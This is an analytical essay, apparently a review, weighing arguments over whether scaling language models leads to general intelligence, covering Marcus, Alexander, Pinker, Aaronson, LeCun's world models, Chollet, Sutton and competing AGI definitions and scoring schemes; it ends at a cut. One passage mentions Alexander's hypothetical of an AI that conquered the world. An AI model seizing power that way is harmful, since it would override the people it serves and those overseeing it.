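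Alexander argued that people acquire abstract reasoning with effort, from a culture that practises it. He put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, against 63 per cent for GPT-3, yet nobody thinks that five-year-olds lack a part of the brain that adults have. He also cited an interview by the psychologist A. R. Luria with a peasant in Uzbekistan. Luria told the peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that a certain place always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen.

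He also argued from biology. When one part of the brain dies, another can often take over its work, which suggests that the parts don't work in fundamentally different ways. He thought the roughly five million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated were long enough for a larger brain to evolve, but not a new brain design.

One child is a very small sample, and similar scores do not show that the child and GPT-3 were doing similar things. The peasant may have understood the question and declined to engage with it. The argument still shows that a system that fails some reasoning problems may have part of the ability, so Marcus could not infer "it has no model of the world" from "it makes ridiculous mistakes" without further evidence about how the system works. Alexander called himself "honestly close to 50-50" on his own theory.

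A later version of GPT-3 passed between five and seven of nine prompts that Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing. But Alexander pointed out in *My Bet* that somebody could also fix ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, so that it stopped greeting people in the middle of a conversation, and a critic would still be right that it had nothing like human intelligence.

His fallback argument doesn't depend on how minds work. He imagined alien archaeologists who study an AI that took over the world and conclude that it was only matching patterns from the careers of Alexander the Great and Caesar. They might be right, but that would matter little to the people the AI had conquered.

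### Pinker and Aaronson

Steven Pinker thought both sides were arguing about something that did not exist. In June 2022, he sent Aaronson an essay on the dispute, which Aaronson published with his own response in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022).

Pinker doubted that people think the way GPT-3 does. It had trained on half a trillion words, by his estimate about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. He also objected to the question of whether scaling such models would produce AGI, because he considered "general intelligence" meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A strategy that is clever for winning at basketball is stupid for someone trying to lose, so he thought there were as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected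 "just better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose intelligence. He admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, but he did not think being astonished by them amounted to an analysis of where they were heading.

Aaronson conceded that he had no definition of general intelligence either, so he offered an example: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity some days later. Together with sped-up copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, it would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. If the brain is a kind of computer, such an AI is possible in principle, since it could simulate Einstein's neurons. Whether anyone can build something comparable is then an engineering question. Aaronson allowed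 that all progress so far might have covered 0 per cent of the distance.

Pinker answered that current AI was not moving in that direction, since nobody was copying Einstein's brain. He also doubted that speed would achieve what Aaronson wanted. He argued that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, including world politics, and that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster barely helps. He added that science has to wait for experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten.

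Aaronson called the point about search a "switcheroo", since the simulated Einstein already had Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through the possible theories, in addition to the extra speed. Ernest Davis, who had worked with both Marcus and Aaronson on the DALL-E 2 test, replied with the example of a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms. Sped up a thousandfold, that physicist would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a faster Einstein would have produced his great papers within days, but doubted that anyone could say how much more would have followed.

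Another reader, Andrew Gauthier, found what seems to be the weak point in Pinker's definition. The same player can work out different strategies for different sets of basketball rules, and can also drive a car and look after a baby. The intelligence that matters for AGI belongs to whatever produces the strategies.

Pinker and Aaronson continued their debate in July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can describe Superman and would recognise him, he argued, but scaling up steroids would not produce X-ray vision. Aaronson replied that this was a new position. He distinguished a square circle, which is incoherent because nobody could recognise one, from a perpetual motion machine, which is coherent but physically impossible. If superintelligence was like the perpetual motion machine, Pinker needed a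 reason to think it impossible. Aaronson argued that the human brain was a poor guide to the limit of intelligence, because the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply had restricted its size, and it had not evolved to do algebra.

Aaronson made the stronger argument about whether the idea makes sense. This gives the progress view only limited support, because his example works by copying a brain and is not evidence of where a text predictor leads. Pinker's complaint that people were reasoning from amazement was fair in 2022, but some of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that no one used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief except to show off, and people now use its successors for both every day. Aaronson had named original mathematical proofs as one of the things to watch for by the end of the decade, and AI has since produced many.

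### Claims that AGI has begun or arrived

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor at the time, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of an early version of GPT-4. They tested it on mathematics, programming, law, medicine and many other subjects, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. In their most memorable test, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognisable animal. When they deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to add it back, it put a horn on the head. They acknowledged that their approach was informal, and that the model planned badly and did not learn from experience.

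Marcus objected that neither company had disclosed GPT-4's training data, so no outsider could judge how new the tasks were. This is a serious problem for the exam questions but less so for the missing horn, because the model had to work out which shapes in an unfamiliar piece of code were the head. However, the horn was one striking example and not a systematic test.

By the end of the year, some experts were claiming that current language models already were AGIs. *Position* (2023), a proposal for grading progress toward AGI, mentions both this view and the weaker one that the models showed "sparks" of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who held the stronger view, compared the models to ENIAC, now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later machines are vastly better. They thought the important step was "in-context learning", in which a model picks up a task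 from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. They argued that this let the models attempt anything a user could describe, rather than only what their engineers had planned for, as in a narrow system.

They also divided critics of neural networks into two kinds. An empirical critic expects the method to fail a test, and is wrong if it passes. A prescriptive critic demands that an intelligent system also be built in a particular way, such as with explicit symbols. They saw no reason to accept such a demand if the tests were good enough.

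*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus and Davis, 2023) argues that people who see general intelligence in current models have lowered the bar for it. Marcus's nine-year-old could do five-digit multiplication better than models that were said to handle nearly any information task. The paper also argues that being useful for unplanned purposes doesn't make a system generally intelligent, since the World Wide Web is useful in that way too. Its best argument is against the claim that the most important parts of AGI are already in place. Nobody can know which parts those are until the whole thing exists, so the missing ones may turn out to matter most, just as ENIAC looks like the first of its kind only because people know what came after it.

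Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) could point to much stronger systems in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Writing for the University of California, where all four work, Erika Johnson describes their argument. They began by removing requirements that no person meets, such as never making mistakes or mastering every subject. They also dropped the need for a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They still required breadth across many fields and depth within them.

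They judged this by three levels of increasingly demanding evidence, much as people judge each other. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second is expert performance, which includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is making revolutionary discoveries, which very few people do. They argued that language models had reached the first two levels, and that people require no more than this to consider another person generally intelligent.

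*Nature* also published a short response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who expanded it online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argued that good performance does not reveal what produced it. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but no one credits pigeons with flexible reasoning. They also described a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers even if the material included warnings of uncertainty.

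The news study is good evidence because it found a difference in behaviour that matters in practice and that a score would not show. The pigeon example is less persuasive, because people deny pigeons general intelligence for failing at almost everything else, and Chen and his co-authors proposed the same kind of breadth test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cited a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but productivity gains depend on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They treated AI's mathematical results as isolated recombinations of known techniques, a view that was hard to maintain by the end of the year.

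Company leaders made the same claim in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, but their statements add no evidence to the professors' case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a reporter asked Brockman whether this was an official announcement, and he answered that the term had become more of a spiritual concept, connected with the company's mission.

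### From steady improvement to generality

Alexander made the simplest argument from past progress to future progress by imagining a test that contains every reasoning problem anyone might ask a person. If GPT-2 got 20 per cent right and GPT-3 got 40, why shouldn't some later GPT get 100?

The two scores are consistent with many paths for later models. If each later gain were half the one before, the scores would run 20, 40, 50, 55, and never pass 60, though every new model would be better than the last. Similarly, the monkey in Stuart Dreyfus's analogy gets steadily higher as it climbs a tree, but it can't reach the moon that way. Scaling laws can't be used to predict which path the scores will follow, because they describe the loss, and nobody has a formula that connects the loss to a score on such a test.

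A trend also needs resources to continue. At the end of 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Will scaling work?* as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic, and the sceptic opened by warning that good text would run out the following year. Models kept improving, but increasingly because developers turned to reinforcement learning and had models reason for longer when in use. A believer can fairly say that neural networks got past another obstacle, but the sceptic can just as fairly reply that the original method needed help, and that finding new methods in time so far doesn't guarantee that people will find the next one.

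The progress view claims only that neural networks are getting closer to generality, and the evidence for that is good. A single model now handles many more kinds of task than one could in 2022, including some that nobody prepared it for. This is greater generality by the definition that Wang and Goertzel gave before any of these systems existed. Predicting that neural networks will reach generality also requires assuming that this kind of training can provide everything essential. Alexander did not assume that. In 2022 he gave a 90 per cent chance that the first widely accepted AGI would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3, but only a 40 per cent chance that this would happen without another major change of method.

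## The case that the progress is real but current models are the wrong route

Alexander's forecast allowed for another major change of method before AGI. People who think current models are the wrong route expect a change so large that improving today's language models does little to bring it closer. They disagree about what is missing.

The best known of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He objects to language models in particular. In April 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told an audience that language models are useful, but that on the path to human-level intelligence they are "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" (The Next Web, 2024). According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he raised about a billion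 dollars for his own company, AMI Labs.

### The argument that errors accumulate

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun argues that any token may take the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model can't find its way back. PPC Land quotes the formula from his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025. With *e* as the chance of such an error at each token and *n* as the number of tokens, it is:

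chance that the answer is correct = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The table applies it to three error rates.

| Chance of a fatal error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent | practically none |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

A model with a 1 per cent chance of error per token would almost never write a thousand tokens correctly, and a thousand tokens is a page or two of text. LeCun concluded that language models "cannot be made factual" and are not controllable.

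The algebra is right, but the blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that it assumes errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. LeCun's slide stated the independence assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Suppose one answer in ten has errors in a tenth of its tokens, while the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 1 per cent per token, yet 90 per cent of the answers are correct, however long they are.

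The evidence is stronger against the assumption that a model cannot recover from its errors. A model that has written a false step can write "that is wrong" and go back. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero began re-examining its own steps during reinforcement learning, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. If a model repairs 95 per cent of its errors, a fatal error rate of 1 per cent per token falls to 0.05 per cent, and a 1,000-token answer avoids a fatal error about 61 per cent of the time. An outside check helps even more. If each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of being right and a program can recognise a right answer, ten independent attempts will produce at least one right answer about 99 per cent of the time. The Riemann proof ran to millions of lines because Lean rejected bad steps and Claude could try again.

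A weaker version of the argument survives. Errors that neither the model nor a checker notices still accumulate, so reliability should fall as tasks get longer. METR, an independent evaluator, found in 2025 that reliability does fall with task length, but also that the length of task models could complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. By LeCun's formula, doubling the length at the same success rate requires roughly halving *e*. His argument would set a fixed limit on language models only if *e* could not keep falling.

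### What LeCun proposes instead

LeCun's case also rests on a comparison of the data that language models and children learn from. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads but can't clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager does. He blames the training data. A typical language model learns from about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the language model gets.

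This comparison is weaker than it looks. It counts bytes, but most of what the eye takes in nearly repeats what it took in a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth still learn to reason well. LeCun's own favoured methods also use far more data than a child does. V-JEPA 2, a video model from his former team at Meta, trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake.

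LeCun's objection to today's agents is more substantial. He says they go straight from a situation to an action, without working out what the action would lead to. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling this "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly a dangerous one. He wants agents to have a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An agent with a world model can predict the results of different actions and choose the ones that work.

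LeCun thinks that predicting every pixel, as video generators do, is a mistake. Much of what a camera records, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and irrelevant. AMI Labs cites this as its reason for avoiding generative methods with sensor data. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Another, the predictor, takes this representation and an action, and predicts the representation of the next image. Training reduces the distance between this prediction and the representation the encoder produces for the next image, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details.

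Training could also fail if the encoder gave every image the same representation, because the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. Developers call this collapse, and one way to prevent it is to add a penalty that forces the representations to spread out.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions:

chosen actions = the sequence that makes (distance between predicted final state and goal state) as small as possible

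For long tasks, LeCun wants to stack several such models. His example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level plans only to get to the airport and catch a plane. The level below works out how to reach the street and find a taxi, so no level has to plan the whole journey as a series of muscle movements.

### What AMI Labs has shown

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, built such a stack in *H-JEPA*, published in October. Each level has its own representation and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. Their most striking result comes from a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way through a maze using images. It succeeded 18 per cent of the time with one level and 73 per cent with three, which also needed less computation for planning.

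They also found that the higher levels lost most of the information about the position of the robot's legs, which changes quickly, but kept the robot's location in the maze. Nobody had told the network to make that distinction. When they forced all the levels to share one representation, the three-level system succeeded only a little more than half as often, so the abstraction helped in addition to the division into shorter steps.

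The gains were not consistent. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63 per cent. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, the three-level system did badly even with the most computation, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to provide enough training data. All four planning environments were simulations with a fixed camera and background. The team also made plans from videos of real robots, but tested them only offline.

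Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) did use a real robot arm in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, earlier work for Meta and several universities. They gave the arm a single picture of the goal, and adding a second level of planning raised its success at picking up and placing objects from 0 to 70 per cent.

Both papers address compounding prediction error, a problem that LeCun's critics could also raise against his approach. A JEPA planner, like a language model, repeatedly feeds its own predictions back in as input, and Zhang and colleagues give compounding error as one reason for adding levels. The problem is therefore not grounds for choosing between language models and world models, since both need ways to keep errors small or correct them.

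AMI Labs has papers and research code, but as of 25 November 2026 it had no product, public interface or official model release, according to FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product* (2026). In July, AMI Labs hoped to put its model to industrial use in 2027. LeCun said at Brown that within five years, "at the very best", people might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

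The positive case for his route is weak so far. The experiments show that planning at several levels helps in small worlds, but Dreyfus's warning about first steps applies to a robot in a maze at least as much as it did to DALL-E 2. The company is also only a year old and has had much less time and money than the makers of language models, so its results are weak evidence on whether those models are a dead end.

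LeCun has narrowed his criticism. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In both fields a computer can check an answer, which was also Marcus's point about the Riemann proof.

### Chollet and the lost years

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their frontier research, and that excitement about language models had drawn money and talent away from everything else.

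The claim about secrecy is easy to confirm, since OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method. The number of years is harder to confirm, because that would require knowing which neglected idea would have worked and how soon somebody would have found it. Other approaches now also benefit from the chips and trained researchers that the boom paid for, and by 2026 investors were willing to put a billion dollars into LeCun's alternative.

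Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, notes that the remark is circulating again, but Chollet's view changed soon after he made it. In December 2024, within six months of blaming OpenAI for delaying AGI, he tested the company's reasoning model o3 on his own benchmark of visual puzzles. He called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. This was some of the ability he had found missing, though he did not think o3 was AGI.

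Chollet still looked for another route, and in 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that combines deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves a problem. A neural network guides the search so that the computer doesn't have to try every possible program.

### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is the favourite text of people who believe in scaling, and many of them were surprised to learn that he does not believe in language models. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an April 2025 essay, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits. In their view, an AI that imitates people can match them at many things but will struggle to discover what no person knows. They wanted agents that learn over long periods from the results of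 their own actions. The rewards would come from the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, and not only from a person's opinion of an answer.

Sutton put the case against language models more bluntly in an interview with Patel that September. He said intelligence means achieving goals, which a system learns to do by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting when the result differs from its prediction. In his view, a language model learns to predict what a person would say next rather than what would happen next. It also can't learn from ordinary conversation once people are using it, because nothing in the conversation establishes what the right answer was.

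Patel suggested that imitation could provide a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that researchers had often tried to start with human knowledge and add a general method later. He said they became attached to the human knowledge and lost to others who had started without it.

The essay's best example makes this doubtful. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started from a pre-trained language model and about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated around 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to verify them. AlphaProof therefore learned from experience, and the human material seems to have helped. Developers now train most leading models with similar rewards in mathematics and programming, so Sutton's description, though very accurate for pre-training, describes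 the whole training process less accurately each year.

His objection remains strong for what happens after training. A doctor finds out whether a treatment worked and remembers the result for the next patient, whereas a language model's weights do not change when it is used.

### Schulman on chat

daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to* paraphrases October 2026 posts by John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and helped build ChatGPT. In this account, Schulman asked why superhuman chat models had not brought AGI closer, and answered that conversational ability and general intelligence are different, so improving one doesn't automatically produce the other.

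The paraphrase deserves some caution. It presents the posts as a sign that OpenAI's own researchers doubt the company's direction, but Schulman left OpenAI in 2024 and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company. He had also sounded very different a month earlier, when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, brought him together with the researchers Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. There he predicted that AI might surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work on a computer in only three to four years, according to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*

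Schulman's two statements are compatible if he is criticising the training of models to be pleasant to talk to. He could think that was a detour and still expect neural networks to reach AGI through reinforcement learning and agents. On that reading, he agrees with the sceptics about viral conversations and with the progress view about the underlying technology.

### The abilities said to be missing

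Three gaps come up again and again in these arguments: learning after deployment, planning, and learning from few examples.

The evidence is best for the first. Developers can keep training a model on new material, but O'Neill said on Patel's podcast that after a few hundred small updates it begins to lose general abilities it had learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Millidge described a basic tension between being able to change and staying stable, which is why companies eventually train a new base model from scratch.

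A model can get round the problem by picking up a task from its prompt, or by keeping notes and reading them later. Developers can also update the model often. O'Neill described how Cursor, which makes coding software, tests a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. 张 reports that the three researchers expected these cycles to become even shorter. Good notes might be enough for many jobs, but keeping them isn't the same as acquiring a skill. JEPA hasn't solved this either, since developers usually keep its weights fixed during use too.

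AI agents could hardly finish day-long software jobs without some way of choosing steps that lead to a distant goal. They write out plans, run code, see what happens and revise. LeCun might answer that this is trial and error, with no prediction of consequences. Trial and error works well when a failed attempt does no harm, but much less well with a car or a patient. LeCun's dinner table example is still a fair challenge in the physical world. Millidge, who is far more optimistic about language models, also said that if AI has not transformed the world by 2036, a persistent gap between simulation and reality would be a likely reason.

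The two sides often measure different things when they discuss learning from few examples. Pinker compares training GPT-3 from nothing with a child learning to speak, and by that measure people are still far ahead. Once trained, however, a model may need only a few examples, or none. The Decoder reports that Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, pointed in a debate with LeCun to olympiad problems that models had solved even though the problems were not in their training data. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, counts rapid learning among GPT-6 Astra's major advances but finds no proof yet of robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

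A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 17 years seeing, moving and watching other people drive. A fair comparison would be between those 20 hours and the additional data a trained model needs to learn a new skill. The gap between the two is now small in many cases for office work and programming, but it is still large for driving and housework.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

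In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of AI researchers. Voss reports that 475 responded and that 76 per cent considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" (the panel's wording) would achieve AGI.

The sample is decent but not representative. Most respondents were academics, who have less contact with the newest models than researchers at the leading companies and a smaller financial stake in the answer. The survey also predates the olympiad gold medals of 2025 and the mathematical proofs of 2026, so it doesn't show what the same people would say now.

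The wording is a bigger problem. "Current approaches" might mean next-token prediction alone, or it might include the reinforcement learning that was already producing reasoning models. "Scaling up" leaves out new methods. Both LeCun and someone who expected AGI from a language model with a better memory could therefore have answered "unlikely". Alexander's 2022 forecast would probably have put him in the 76 per cent too. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers thought scaling was not enough, but it did not ask whether they thought language models were a step towards AGI or the wrong route.

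## How to measure progress toward general intelligence

AI forecasts can shift by decades when the definition of the goal changes. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites surveys in which experts gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts gave even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the experts understood the questions.

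Aguilera Briones also used rival definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held if AGI means performing well on tasks, but failed if it means having the full set of human cognitive abilities or learning new skills efficiently. Under an economic definition, the result was inconclusive without evidence that the systems replace workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration, not a measurement. But it shows how people who agree about everything a model does can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

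### How the meaning of AGI shifted

Mark Gubrud's 1997 article described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that people could use almost anywhere they would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) compares this description with the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's later book. That definition required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

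Later definitions of AGI differ widely in how much they require. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one from Marcus, who asked for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's, and another that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

Agüera y Arcas complained in a September 2026 interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or want to know whether a machine is conscious. He treats generality as separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

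### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against the habit of judging AI by its skill at tasks that developers know in advance. He argued that developers can "buy" such skill, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited examples, and that neither shows whether the system could cope with anything else. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a simplified version, which amounts to:

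intelligence = speed of acquiring new skills ÷ (experience + prior knowledge + built-in structure)

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard, one in 100 practice games and the other in 10 million. A test of skill would rank them equal, but Chollet would consider the first far more intelligent. Under his full definition, a program is also more intelligent if the new situations it handles differ more from its practice, and its intelligence is always relative to a particular range of tasks.

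Chollet doesn't think anything can be intelligent at everything. People, for example, are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person tends to do well at running, swimming and basketball, but would not survive on Venus. He therefore measured intelligence relative to people, and wanted tests that need no knowledge beyond what people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that agents pursue goals. He designed his ARC-AGI puzzles along these lines.

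In practice, the bottom half of the fraction, prior experience, is hard to measure. The argument about the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours was partly about whether to count the 17 years before them. Nobody can remove what a language model has read, so a tester has to find tasks that its reading didn't prepare it for, and can rarely be sure that it didn't. The definition also leaves out expertise that people value even if it took a long time to acquire, such as an experienced doctor's. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more.

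### DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on what they can do, regardless of how they came to do it. They used two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" would reach the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" would reach the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system would outperform everyone. The lowest level, "Emerging", included the general systems of about 2024. AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but as a narrow system that only played Go.

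*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this makes generality all or nothing, and proposed five grades of breadth instead. The objection matters to a dispute about progress because a system that went from ten kinds of task to a thousand might stay in the same category. The levels also came without a test, and "most tasks" is vague until someone lists the tasks.

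Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, began to fill this gap in March 2026. They divided cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

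Testers would give a system a range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so they could not end up in training data. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same tools. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while a system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle in some.

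Nobody can draw up a full profile yet because there are few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build some in a blog post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

The framework's list of abilities does not include image generation, which Burnell and colleagues mention only as an ability that AI systems have and people lack. Getting better at generating images would therefore improve a system's profile only if the system also got better at a listed ability, such as perception.

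### OpenAI's economic definition

The test in OpenAI's charter is whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This test has an advantage over exams because a job requires someone to be reliable for months and to deal with whatever comes up.

But the definition is vague. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Much paid work is physical, so a model without a capable robot might fall short even if it could outthink everyone. The target also moves, because work that machines make very cheap becomes a smaller part of the economy. A system that succeeds at one kind of work could therefore end up further from the threshold.

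Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject profit thresholds for AGI like the one OpenAI reportedly agreed on with Microsoft, because narrow technology such as the iPhone can also make large profits.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. This group of 33 includes both Marcus and people who expect AGI much sooner than he does, so the definition has support on both sides of the dispute.

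The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of results on human cognitive tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
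| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, which the testers might check by asking for yesterday's grocery list. Both also got none of the retrieval score's four points for avoiding made-up facts. GPT-5 still scored zero for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube. A third of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

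The mathematics questions go up to about calculus, and GPT-5 already got full marks on them. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis therefore couldn't score higher in mathematics than one that is good at school and first-year university problems. Producing images and short videos is worth 3 of the 100 total points, and GPT-5 got 2 of those.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten scores equally is a choice. A total can also hide a serious gap. They point out that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to fix this with the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls down the result. Under this measure, GPT-4's general knowledge score drops from 80 per cent to 6.3 per cent because of a single zero for culture. This seems too harsh,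 since GPT-4 had full marks for science and history. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores, which avoids both hiding gaps and over-penalising them.

It is harder to decide whether tests should give credit for workarounds. Developers make up for missing memory with very long prompts, and for unreliable recall with web search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. An agent that saves a grocery list in a file and reads it out the next day has done what the user wanted, and denying it credit means judging it by how it stores the list. But Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that such workarounds will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, and testers can check this prediction without considering how the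 memory works.

### The general factor

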